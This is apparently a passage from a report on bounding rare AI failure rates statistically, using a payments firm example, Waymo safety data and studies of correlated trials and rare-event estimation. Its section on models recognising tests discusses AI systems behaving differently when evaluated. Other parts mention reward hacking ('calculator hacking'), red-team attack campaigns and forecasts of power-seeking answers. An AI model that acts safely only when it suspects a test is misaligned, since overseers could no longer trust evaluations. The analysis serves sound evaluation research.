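The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 has an annex on the same calculation. According to exida's *Effects of Non‐Uniform Software Input Sampling on Confidence Levels Achieved*, it prescribes how many inputs in a row software must process correctly to meet each safety level with a given confidence. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, set out the numbers for systems that act only on demand:

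| Safety level | Probability of failure on demand must be below | Failure-free demands at 95% | Failure-free demands at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 46 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |

These are the rule of three and its 99% version. The payments firm needs 200 times as many clean trials as the strictest level in the table requires.

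Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their paper because they thought the annex was sparse and sometimes misleading. Developers often wanted to look up their software's failure-free hours in the table and claim a safety level. In a typical case, a client has about 100 million failure-free hours from an operating system and wants to use it in a new product. That is more than enough hours, but they support the claim only if the new product will give the software the same mix of inputs and somebody would have noticed every failure.

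One of their examples shows how a small difference can invalidate the claim. Some software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The old records may contain no case of this, because nobody counts maintenance as normal operation. If the new product occasionally produces that combination by accident, the software will fail repeatedly, even though almost all its inputs match the old ones.

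Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that the two mixes of inputs must be identical, which hardly any firm could prove. But their warning is useful to anyone buying an AI system. A vendor whose system has made 50 million clean payments for other companies has eight times as many trials as the payments firm's limit requires, but those payments are little evidence of how the system would handle invoices in a currency that none of those companies used.

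### Driverless cars

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers then caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the human rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. If the cars were really 20% safer than people, the company would need about 11 billion miles to show it, or 500 years with the same fleet.

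Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the first calculation. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction. That implies about three such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. With three failures, the upper bound is 7.8 ÷ n, or about 0.03 crashes per million miles, well below the human benchmark of 0.21.

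Waymo prepared this comparison itself, but independent researchers have also found large differences. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, studied about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) adds that injury crashes were 81% less common, although Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than the human rate.

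The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference in deaths, so it includes them in the serious-injury figures instead of reporting them separately. Since at most about three of its crashes can have been fatal, the upper bound is about 2.9 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. If none of the crashes was fatal, the bound would be about 1.1, roughly equal to the human rate.

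Even that comparison would be rough. Kalra and Paddock's rate covers every kind of road in the country, while Waymo's figures cover only surface streets in a few cities. Waymo also combines miles driven by many versions of its software, so the current version has driven far fewer than 271 million miles.

The large drop in serious injuries makes a drop in deaths likely, because many of the same mistakes cause both. But the evidence is indirect, since a driving system could avoid most ordinary crashes and still have a rare fault that kills people.

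Waymo may be able to show fairly soon whether its fatal crash rate is no worse than an average driver's. By the rule of three, it needs 275 million miles if it has had no fatal crashes, about 435 million if it has had one and about 578 million if it has had two. When Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show this. A bigger fleet has since made the wait much shorter, and Clubic reports that Waymo added 50 million miles in the three months to June 2026.

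Unlike Waymo, the payments firm can't shorten its test by growing. This is because the firm limits catastrophes per decade, while Waymo compares its death rate per mile with that of human drivers.

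## Correcting for trials that are related or out of date

Every upper bound so far assumes that the trials are independent and that they come from the conditions the system will meet in later use. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) lists both among the assumptions in IEC 61508. Engineers could come close to meeting them when they ran 5,000 simulated emergencies on the shutdown system at Sizewell B, because such a system resets after every shutdown and faces a known range of events. The payments firm is less able to meet them, because its invoices arrive in batches from the same suppliers and next year's may go to a different version of the AI.

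### The effective number of trials

Trials are independent if the result of one gives no clue to the result of another. A hundred invoices from one supplier, all with the same layout, are not independent, because an AI that misreads the currency on one will probably misread it on the others. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of trials:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

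Here n is the number of trials and m is the average size of a group of related cases. The correlation within groups, ρ (rho), is 0 if results in the same group are no more alike than results from different groups, and 1 if every case in a group has the same result.

Suppose a firm runs 30,000 trials in 300 groups of 100 similar cases, and ρ is 0.1:

30,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.1) = 30,000 ÷ 10.9 ≈ 2,750

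A clean record then gives an upper bound of about 1 in 920 instead of 1 in 10,000. The result depends heavily on ρ:

| ρ | Effective number of trials | Upper bound from a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 15,075 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 2,752 | 1 in 920 |
| 0.5 | 594 | 1 in 200 |
| 1 | 300 | 1 in 100 |

Real values cover most of this range. *A platform trial design for preventive vaccines against Marburg virus* uses a ρ of about 0.05 from an Ebola vaccine trial in Guinea. With about 80 people in each group, 600 infections provided as much information as about 150 independent ones. Tests of AI can have much higher correlations. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, researchers generated about 45 questions from each rule, and ρ averaged 0.90 across 30 models. The whole benchmark provided only as much information as about 130 independent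 questions, roughly one-fortieth of the number asked.

Anyone judging a vendor's claim should therefore ask what the vendor counted as a trial. Kaur (2026) gives an example in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, from Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model. The company found harmful responses to four of 328 prompts, but had sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers therefore can't work out the rate per response, which is what matters to users.

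### When there are no failures to measure

A firm that has seen no catastrophic failures can't measure how strongly they cluster. It can estimate ρ from smaller errors, such as overpayments above $10,000, but catastrophic failures may cluster more.

The formula also corrects the uncertainty in an average, not the chance of seeing no failures. Kaur therefore treats it as a rough guide and prefers a beta-binomial model, which also needs a value for ρ but lets the failure rate vary from group to group. In the example above, with ρ still at 0.1, that model makes the clean record worth about 6,900 independent trials instead of the formula's 2,750.

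The cautious alternative is to count each group as one trial. If the firm picked one case from each of its 300 groups, it would have 300 independent clean trials and an upper bound of 1 in 100, whatever ρ is. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) similarly treats six rewordings of a question as one unit.

The payments firm handles invoices in batches of 100, so a clean year contains 2,000 clean batches. Counting batches gives an upper bound of about 1 in 670, compared with 1 in 67,000 if every payment is independent. The right bound is probably somewhere in between. If the same supplier appears in many batches, the batches are related too, and the firm should group its invoices by supplier.

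### What many copies can and cannot add

Running many copies of the AI on the same invoices helps find mistakes it makes at random. If the AI misreads a particular invoice one time in 50, a single run will probably miss the problem and 200 runs will almost certainly find it. But the copies share training and blind spots, and repeating an old invoice doesn't show how the AI would handle a new one.

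*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten judgments of the same item by one model were equivalent to only 1.1 to 1.8 independent judgments, depending on the model. More repeats could never raise that number above 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between repeated judgments. This limit was about 2 for the least repetitive model. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, has 6,750 runs per model but only 225 different cases, so treating every run as independent would make its margins of error about 5.5 times too small.

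Suppose the payments firm runs each of a year's 200,000 invoices ten times without a catastrophe. If these two million trials were independent, the upper bound on the risk of a catastrophe would be 1 in 670,000. If ten repeats provide only as much evidence as 1.1 to 1.8 independent trials, as in that study, the bound rises to between 1 in 120,000 and 1 in 73,000.

Running more copies in parallel can also miss errors that appear only after time passes. In March 2026 Anthropic changed its coding agent, Claude Code, to clear old reasoning from any session left idle for over an hour. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a bug made the agent keep clearing it on every later turn, so it forgot why it was doing things. A thousand copies that each finished an invoice in a minute would not have triggered this bug, because none would have been idle for an hour.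 The change had passed code reviews and several kinds of tests, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

As Bishop and Povyakalo explain, faster testing works only if a system's response doesn't depend on how long it has run since its last reset. An agent that builds up notes, or works from records it has altered itself, doesn't meet this condition. To test such an agent, a few copies have to run for weeks.

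Some faults depend on the date, such as those caused by a year-end change in tax rates, and others depend on an outage. If the exchange-rate service fails for one hour a year, a 33-hour run of two million archived invoices has about a 0.4% chance of overlapping with that hour. Even if it did, every copy would face the same outage, so thousands of affected payments would amount to roughly one trial of how the AI handles an outage.

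The firm can instead create these conditions by changing the test system's clock or switching off a service. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness this way. They rerun tasks with tools that time out or return errors, and with changed date formats and renamed fields, and compare the agent's accuracy with its normal accuracy. These runs can expose a weakness, but to calculate a failure rate the firm must also know how often the conditions occur.

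### Failures with a common cause

When one fault spoils many outputs, the losses come close together. The payments firm makes 800 payments each working day. Suppose an update makes the AI read yen as dollars, 1% of invoices are in yen, and each mistake costs at least $1 million. The firm would make eight catastrophic payments a day. If the fault took two weeks to fix, about as long as the Claude Code bug lasted, the firm would make 80 such payments, as many as it tolerates in 800 years.

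Even a small change can affect every output. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's instructions to shorten its answers. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line after four days. The models had not changed, so a customer who logged only the model version would have had no record of the change.

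*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) shows mathematically that adding more agents doesn't reduce the risk from a shock common to all of them, such as a bad update or a prompt injection (text that tricks an AI into following an attacker's instructions). The paper recommends separating agents from each other and using different models.

The same problem can affect many firms at once. If the payments firm, its bank and its suppliers all use one model to check bank details, a forgery that fools one of them will probably fool the others. Insurers worry about such simultaneous losses.

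Using models from different companies is only a partial remedy, as it was for AI graders. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, found that the errors of two strong models from different companies were more correlated than those of two weak models from the same company. Some models may also be related in ways their users can't see. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the models.

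Whether combining different models is still worthwhile depends on the task. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write 48 versions of the missile program from Knight and Leveson's experiment. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. But when three versions voted, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and about two thirds of the trios never failed. Voting did not help on the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

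### New kinds of case

Even a small share of unfamiliar cases can raise the failure rate far above the limit. Suppose the payments firm starts buying from a new country, and those invoices make up 2% of next year's total. If the AI fails catastrophically on one in 1,000 of them, they add 1 in 50,000 to the overall failure rate, which is 40 times the firm's limit. The firm couldn't detect this from six million clean trials on the old invoices.

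OpenAI has measured how well past cases predict future failures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour to forecast how often each would occur after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases, and the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates.

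The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It put the rate of a behaviour called "calculator hacking" at 1.7 cases per 100,000, when the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the live one. Without those differences, the largest error from using older conversations would have been about 2.5-fold.

This suggests that an inaccurate copy of the payment software could distort the payments firm's test more than slightly old invoices would. But the evidence is limited, because the conversations were at most a few months old and came from ordinary chats. The study's threshold for detecting new misbehaviour was also high, at about 1 in 33,000, or 60 times the firm's limit.

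### Hostile users

If a fraudster finds a wording that makes the AI change a supplier's bank details, the same trick will appear on many more invoices. A failure rate measured on ordinary invoices doesn't account for this, because fraudsters don't behave like a random sample of suppliers. The firm should therefore test attacks separately and report those results separately.

Kaur argues that a whole attack campaign counts as one trial. An expert who makes 100 attempts, each based on the response to the last, has tested one strategy once. A second trial requires another tester to start from the beginning. If 20 such campaigns all fail, the upper bound on the success rate for campaigns of that kind is still 14%.

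A failed attack is also weak evidence of safety if the attackers weren't good enough. Kaur recommends trying the same method on a system known to be vulnerable. Suppose a method succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that a system is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the method instead succeeds against 85% of safe systems, five failed campaigns cut them by a factor of only about 7.6.

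Researchers have little data on how closely their tests resemble real attacks. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the test prompts with. Rabanser and colleagues leave attacks out of their reliability scores, so a high score is no evidence that an agent can resist fraud.

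### Updates to the model and its settings

A model update can change behaviour drastically. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) cites an agent that tests scientific hypotheses. On one benchmark, replacing Claude Sonnet 3.5 with the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 raised the rate at which the agent reported nonexistent effects from 8.2% to 78%.

The customer may not know about an update. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared two tests of ChatGPT-5, from August and October 2025, both under the same model name. In August the model showed roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good, and in October roughly the reverse. GPT-4o's results barely changed between the same two tests, so a difference in how the testers worked is unlikely to explain the reversal.

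Changing a model's settings can also make its test results out of date. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning switched on, the model's answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. But its answers became steadily worse as the harmful share rose when reasoning was off. Firms often reduce reasoning to save money, and a payment agent that passed its test with full reasoning might fail without it.

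Frequent updates also give bad versions more chances to pass. Suppose the payments firm tests an update every month at 95% confidence, and every version is just over the limit. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes within a year is 46%. Sun and colleagues solve this by making each test stricter than the last. In a simplified version of their rule, the allowed risk of a wrong pass for update number r is:

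allowed risk = total risk × 6 ÷ (π² × r²)

These risks add up to the total even if the updates never stop. With a total risk of 5% and a failure limit of 1 in 1,000, the first update needs about 3,500 clean trials, the second 4,900 and the tenth 8,100.

Sun and colleagues could run this many tests cheaply because they used simulated data. They also describe a way to avoid retesting when the model changes. If the AI can only choose between a few fixed procedures that ordinary code carries out, engineers can test what would happen if the AI always made the worst choice, and the result holds for any model. The payments firm could do this by having fixed code take the recipient, amount and currency from an approved purchase order, so the AI only chooses which order matches the invoice.

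### Models that recognise a test

In the worst case, an AI never fails when it recognises a test, and only the trials it mistakes for real work count:

upper bound = 3 ÷ (n × share of trials the AI takes for real work)

If the AI recognised 90% of the payments firm's 200,000 trials as tests, a year without catastrophic errors would put the upper bound on the risk at 1 in 6,700 instead of 1 in 67,000.

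Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an 89% chance of rating a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. The weakest models scored 76%. The newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones, and all three companies have released newer models since.

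The experiment measured what models can recognise when asked, which may be more than they notice while working. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned in about 9% of transcripts that it might be in an evaluation. A model can notice without mentioning it, so it probably noticed more often than that.

It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews conflicting results. In some experiments, making a model more or less aware of a test changed how safely it behaved, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models. In another experiment, adding or removing remarks about being tested had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

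Using real cases is the best available protection against a model suspecting that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, the models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as in live use, and far less often than in traditional safety tests. A shadow run on live invoices has the same advantage, provided the copied payment software doesn't reveal that it is a test.

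### What survives a change, and what a retest can restore

A change in the system or its surroundings doesn't always make earlier trials worthless:

| Change | Effect on earlier clean trials | How to restore the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New model, instructions, reasoning setting or tools | They no longer limit the failure rate | Start a new count, using replayed cases to speed it up |
| New kind of case | They still cover the old kinds | Test the new kind |
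| Different mix of familiar cases | They count after reweighting | Add trials of any rare kind that has become common |
| Conditions that are probably no harder | They count for less | Run a smaller number of new trials |
| New method of attack | They still cover ordinary cases | Run new attack campaigns |
| New definition of a catastrophe | The saved outputs still count | Grade them again |

In the first row, the count restarts from zero, as it does after a fix following a catastrophe. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that a firm can often keep its definitions, scoring rules and test cases after an update, but needs new evidence about the system's outputs if the system has changed materially. The amount of retesting should depend on the stakes, how opaque the change is and how broad a claim the firm wants to make. Models sometimes change so quickly that the planned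 use becomes impractical, but that doesn't make the old evidence valid.

Replaying old cases can cheaply rebuild much of the count of clean trials. Suppose the payments firm runs last year's 200,000 invoices through a new version, which makes the same payment and takes all the same actions as before on all but 200 of them. Graders have already judged the unchanged results, so they only need to check the 200, at a cost of $400 instead of $400,000. If those are clean too, the new version has 200,000 clean trials on last year's mix of invoices.

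The developers must not have used those invoices to improve the new version. Sun and colleagues describe an extreme case, a system that reproduces the right answer on every stored test case and gets everything else wrong. It would pass a replay perfectly. The firm should therefore keep some invoices hidden from the developers and add recent ones.

When a new kind of case appears, the firm only has to test cases of that kind. If invoices from the new country make up 2% of the total, and the firm wants them to add no more than 1 in 100,000 to the overall failure rate, it has to show that fewer than 1 in 2,000 of them go catastrophically wrong. That takes 6,000 clean trials, whereas showing a limit of 1 in 100,000 for all invoices together takes 300,000. The added risk would still be 20 times the firm's tolerance, so clerks might have to keep handling the largest of these invoices.

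*Reusing Statistical Guarantees Under Change* (2026) distinguishes results checked directly under a new rule from results converted using an old relationship that may no longer hold. If the payments firm lowers its limit for a catastrophe from $1 million to $500,000, it can grade its saved payments again under the new limit and count them in full. It shouldn't assume that losses above $500,000 are, say, twice as common as losses above $1 million just because that was true in the past.

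When the system stays the same and only its surroundings change, old trials can partly replace new ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise the usual practice of either keeping or discarding all the old evidence. Their example is a driverless car that moves from winter to summer driving. If the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous and wants to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, then 1,000 failure-free winter trials count for about as much as 120 summer ones.

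With 200 clean summer trials, adding 1,000 winter ones raises the assessor's confidence from 84% to 90%, but further winter trials add little because the assessor's initial beliefs limit how far they can raise it. The payments firm therefore can't assume that 200,000 old trials count as much as 24,000 new ones. The method also doesn't cover software updates, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave to future work.

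## Estimating failures too rare to wait for

Ordinary testing needs millions of trials to check the payments firm's limit because nearly every payment it tests is unlikely to go wrong. Researchers have found ways to learn about rare failures from far fewer trials, mostly by running more trials where failures are likely, or by making failures more common and then correcting for that. These methods depend on assumptions that simply counting failures doesn't require. Most also produce an estimate of the failure rate, which can be too low, instead of an upper bound.

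### Checking risky cases more often

The payments firm can check more of its risky invoices and weight each group's results by that group's share of the year's payments, as it did with its 1,000 largest invoices. Statisticians call this stratified sampling, and it can greatly reduce the number of checks needed.

Suppose the firm can afford 6,000 checks. About 2% of its invoices are in a foreign currency or ask for new bank details, and the AI fails catastrophically on 1 in 1,000 of those but on only 1 in 1,000,000 of the rest. A random sample of 6,000 payments would include about 120 of the risky ones and would have a 12% chance of containing a catastrophe. If the firm checks 3,000 risky payments and 3,000 ordinary ones, the chance rises to 95%. It would expect to find about three, all in the risky group:

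failure rate = 0.02 × (3 ÷ 3,000) + 0.98 × (0 ÷ 3,000) = 1 in 50,000

The true rate in this example is about 1 in 48,000. A random sample would need about 46,000 payments to give an equally precise estimate.

The most precise split gives each group a number of checks proportional to W × √p, where W is the group's share of all payments and p is its failure rate. Here that split would put 39% of the checks in the risky group. The firm doesn't know the failure rates in advance, so it has to guess them or adjust the split as results come in. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a study of AI models for code, includes an adaptive method that sends more checks to groups with a high or uncertain failure rate.

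Oversampling has a cost when no catastrophe turns up. If every group is clean, and n is the number of checks in a group, the 95% upper bound on the overall failure rate is:

upper bound ≈ 3 × the largest value of W ÷ n in any group

With 3,000 checks on ordinary payments, this is 3 × 0.98 ÷ 3,000, or about 1 in 1,000. A clean random sample of 6,000 would have given 1 in 2,000. The firm has doubled its bound by moving checks to the risky group, because it knows less about the other 98% of its payments. But if an exposure cap makes a catastrophe impossible among those payments, only the risky group matters, and the bound falls to 3 × 0.02 ÷ 3,000, or 1 in 50,000. Oversampling is most valuable when another control protects the cases the firm checks less.

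The groups also have to match where the failures are. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) points out that they often match poorly, because whoever chooses the sample doesn't yet know which outputs are wrong. The alternative is to give each case its own risk score, check high-scoring cases more often, and divide each result by the case's chance of selection. This works well when failures are rare and the scores are reliable. If the scores are unreliable, one failure in a low-scoring case can dominate the estimate, since a catastrophic payment with a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection would count as 10,000 catastrophes.

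Cheap AI grading makes it practical to divide a sample into smaller groups. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) reports that Pinterest replaced human labels with AI ones and could then afford enough search queries to fill many small groups. The smallest change in search quality it could detect fell to about a tenth of its previous size. This improvement was in measuring averages, and it would be smaller for rare failures if people had to check every output the AI flagged.

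### Making failures common and correcting for it

Importance sampling can also change the AI instead of the mix of cases. Testers build a version of the model that is more prone to the failure, known as the proposal model, and collect k outputs from it. They then weight each failure by how likely the original model was to write the same output:

estimated failure rate = (1 ÷ k) × the sum, over all failures, of (probability under the original model ÷ probability under the proposal model)

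Suppose a model reads yen as dollars one time in 100,000, and an altered version does so one time in ten. A thousand outputs from the altered version will contain about 100 failures, each with a weight of about 1 in 10,000. The estimate is 100 × (1 ÷ 10,000) ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. Ordinary sampling would need 10 million outputs to find as many failures.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied this to harmful replies. They first gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without trying to bypass the safety training, and sampled 10,000 replies to each. Llama 3.1 8B's default reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply in 10,000 samples. For Olmo 3 7B, the safest of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Llama 3.1 8B at first gave harmful replies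 to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B, but after 1,000 samples per request it had done so for more.

The researchers built the proposal model with activation steering. They measured how the original model's internal activity differed between harmful and harmless examples, then added that difference to its activity as it wrote. A strongly steered model fails often but may fail in ways the original never would, which makes the estimate noisy. They therefore blended the steered model with the original, or switched back to the original after the first few tokens (the word pieces a model writes one at a time), and chose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

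The estimates generally matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a rate near 1 in 10,000. The comparison leaves out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful reply, so it is good evidence only for rates down to roughly 1 in 10,000. Some of the estimates are far lower, including one of 5 in a trillion, and nobody has checked those by direct counting.

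Rewording a request could greatly change the estimated risk. The researchers had another model, Grok 3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about 1 in 1.1 million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest paraphrase. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will behave when other people ask the same thing. The payments firm should likewise expect that two invoices that look alike to a clerk may carry very different risks.

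### When the altered model fails in the wrong ways

Importance sampling can give a badly wrong estimate without any warning in the results. Suppose the AI makes ruinous payments in two ways, by misreading currencies and by accepting forged invoices, and the altered version does only the first more often. Its outputs will contain many currency errors but hardly any accepted forgeries, so the estimate will probably leave out the risk from forged invoices.

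A second difficulty is that small differences compound in long outputs, because each failure's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If every ratio were 1.01, a 1,000-token output would have a weight of about 21,000, and a few outputs could determine the whole estimate.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tried to control both problems by retraining the model in small steps to make the failure more likely, and holding back when the weights became unstable. They tested this on more than 300 rare events, some as rare as one in a billion, with two small models, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. When the event was a particular token appearing at a rate below 1 in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the retraining. The estimates were still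 rough. With 128 samples each on GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates for the rarest events fell within a factor of about 16 of the true rate, on average.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require building a separate model. It repeatedly cuts off a text at some point, lets the model being studied rewrite the rest, and favours changes that make the text more extreme on some score. By combining samples collected at several strengths of this bias, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues estimated how often a tiny model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, it produced none.

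A third approach measures the failure rate where failures are common and follows the trend back. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied a coding error. They had fine-tuned the model Qwen3-8B to compare secret passwords in a way that doesn't leak information through its timing, and it failed when it wrote a plain comparison instead. Fine-tuning changes the probability of each possible next token, so the researchers ran that change in reverse:

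log p(α) = log p(base) + α × [log p(base) − log p(fine-tuned)] − a term that makes the probabilities add up to 1

Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model and setting it to 0 gives the base model. Values above 0 undo the safety training and then go further. At α = 4.5, the model failed on 124 of 1,024 attempts. The token probabilities of those failures also reveal the slope s, which is how fast the logarithm of the failure rate changes with α. The researchers then follow a straight line back to the model they care about, at α = β:

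failure rate at β = failure rate at 4.5 × exp[(β − 4.5) × s]

Over 41 tests, 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. Each needed at most about 1,000 labelled outputs, even for rates as low as 1 in 100,000. However, nothing guarantees that the line is straight, and in the password example it stopped being straight slightly above the range the researchers used. Extrapolation also magnifies small errors. For a true rate of 1 in 100,000 at α = −1, a slope 10% too steep would make the estimate about 2.6 times too low.

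### Running the same case many times

A customer who can't alter the model can still run each case repeatedly, as in Broadwater's stress tests. Those tests are based on a practice in electronics, where engineers run parts at high heat or voltage to make faults appear sooner. The equivalent for a language model is raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is.

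Raising the temperature didn't reliably make models fail more often. Broadwater found that Gemma 3N E4B's failure rate on one set of prompts rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. GPT-OSS-20B's fell from about 8% to about 3% as the temperature rose from 0 to 0.8. Engineers who heat a circuit board know roughly how heat affects its lifetime, but a tester has no such rule for converting a model's failure rate at one temperature into its rate at another. The firm should therefore run its main test at the temperature it will use.

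Broadwater's estimates settled after 20 to 50 samples per prompt, but those failures were common. Rarer failures require more samples. If a model fails on a case one time in 10,000, 50 samples have a 99.5% chance of containing no failures, and the estimate will appear to have settled at zero.

Firms don't have to rerun every case the same number of times. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) ranks prompts that haven't failed yet, using the early results and what the prompts have in common, and uses the remaining budget to rerun those that seem most likely to fail. This is a sensible way to find failures, but to estimate a failure rate, the firm would have to correct for how it chose the cases, as in stratified sampling.

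### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Repeated sampling gives each case its own failure probability, even when most cases never fail during the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict what will happen at much larger volumes. They call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, p, and convert it into a score:

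ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a riskier query. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and minimums, suggests that among the riskiest queries the score follows a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ, then:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers find a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n then gives the highest score to expect among n queries, which converts back into a probability:

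ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) ÷ a

p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

Suppose a firm tests 1,000 invoices, and the line through the riskiest ones gives the first two rows of this made-up table. The same line gives the other two:

| Number of invoices | Failure probability of the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 464 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

The firm would probably see no failures in its test, yet the forecast is that among 100,000 invoices there will be one on which the AI fails about once in 60 attempts. The chance of at least one failure across all n invoices, with one attempt at each, is:

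1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

This can be high even if no single invoice is very risky, because many small probabilities add up.

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some misses were very large.

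The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The extrapolation is an improvement, but a 95% upper bound should be too low at most 5% of the time. A firm that treated these forecasts as 95% bounds would underestimate the risk far more often than it expected.

Most of these tests measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which can be calculated in a single pass through the model, but a real user could get the same information in many other words. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for keywords. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the highest probability of a query producing the keywords would exceed one half. They also forecast how often a model would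 choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, with an average error of 5 percentage points.

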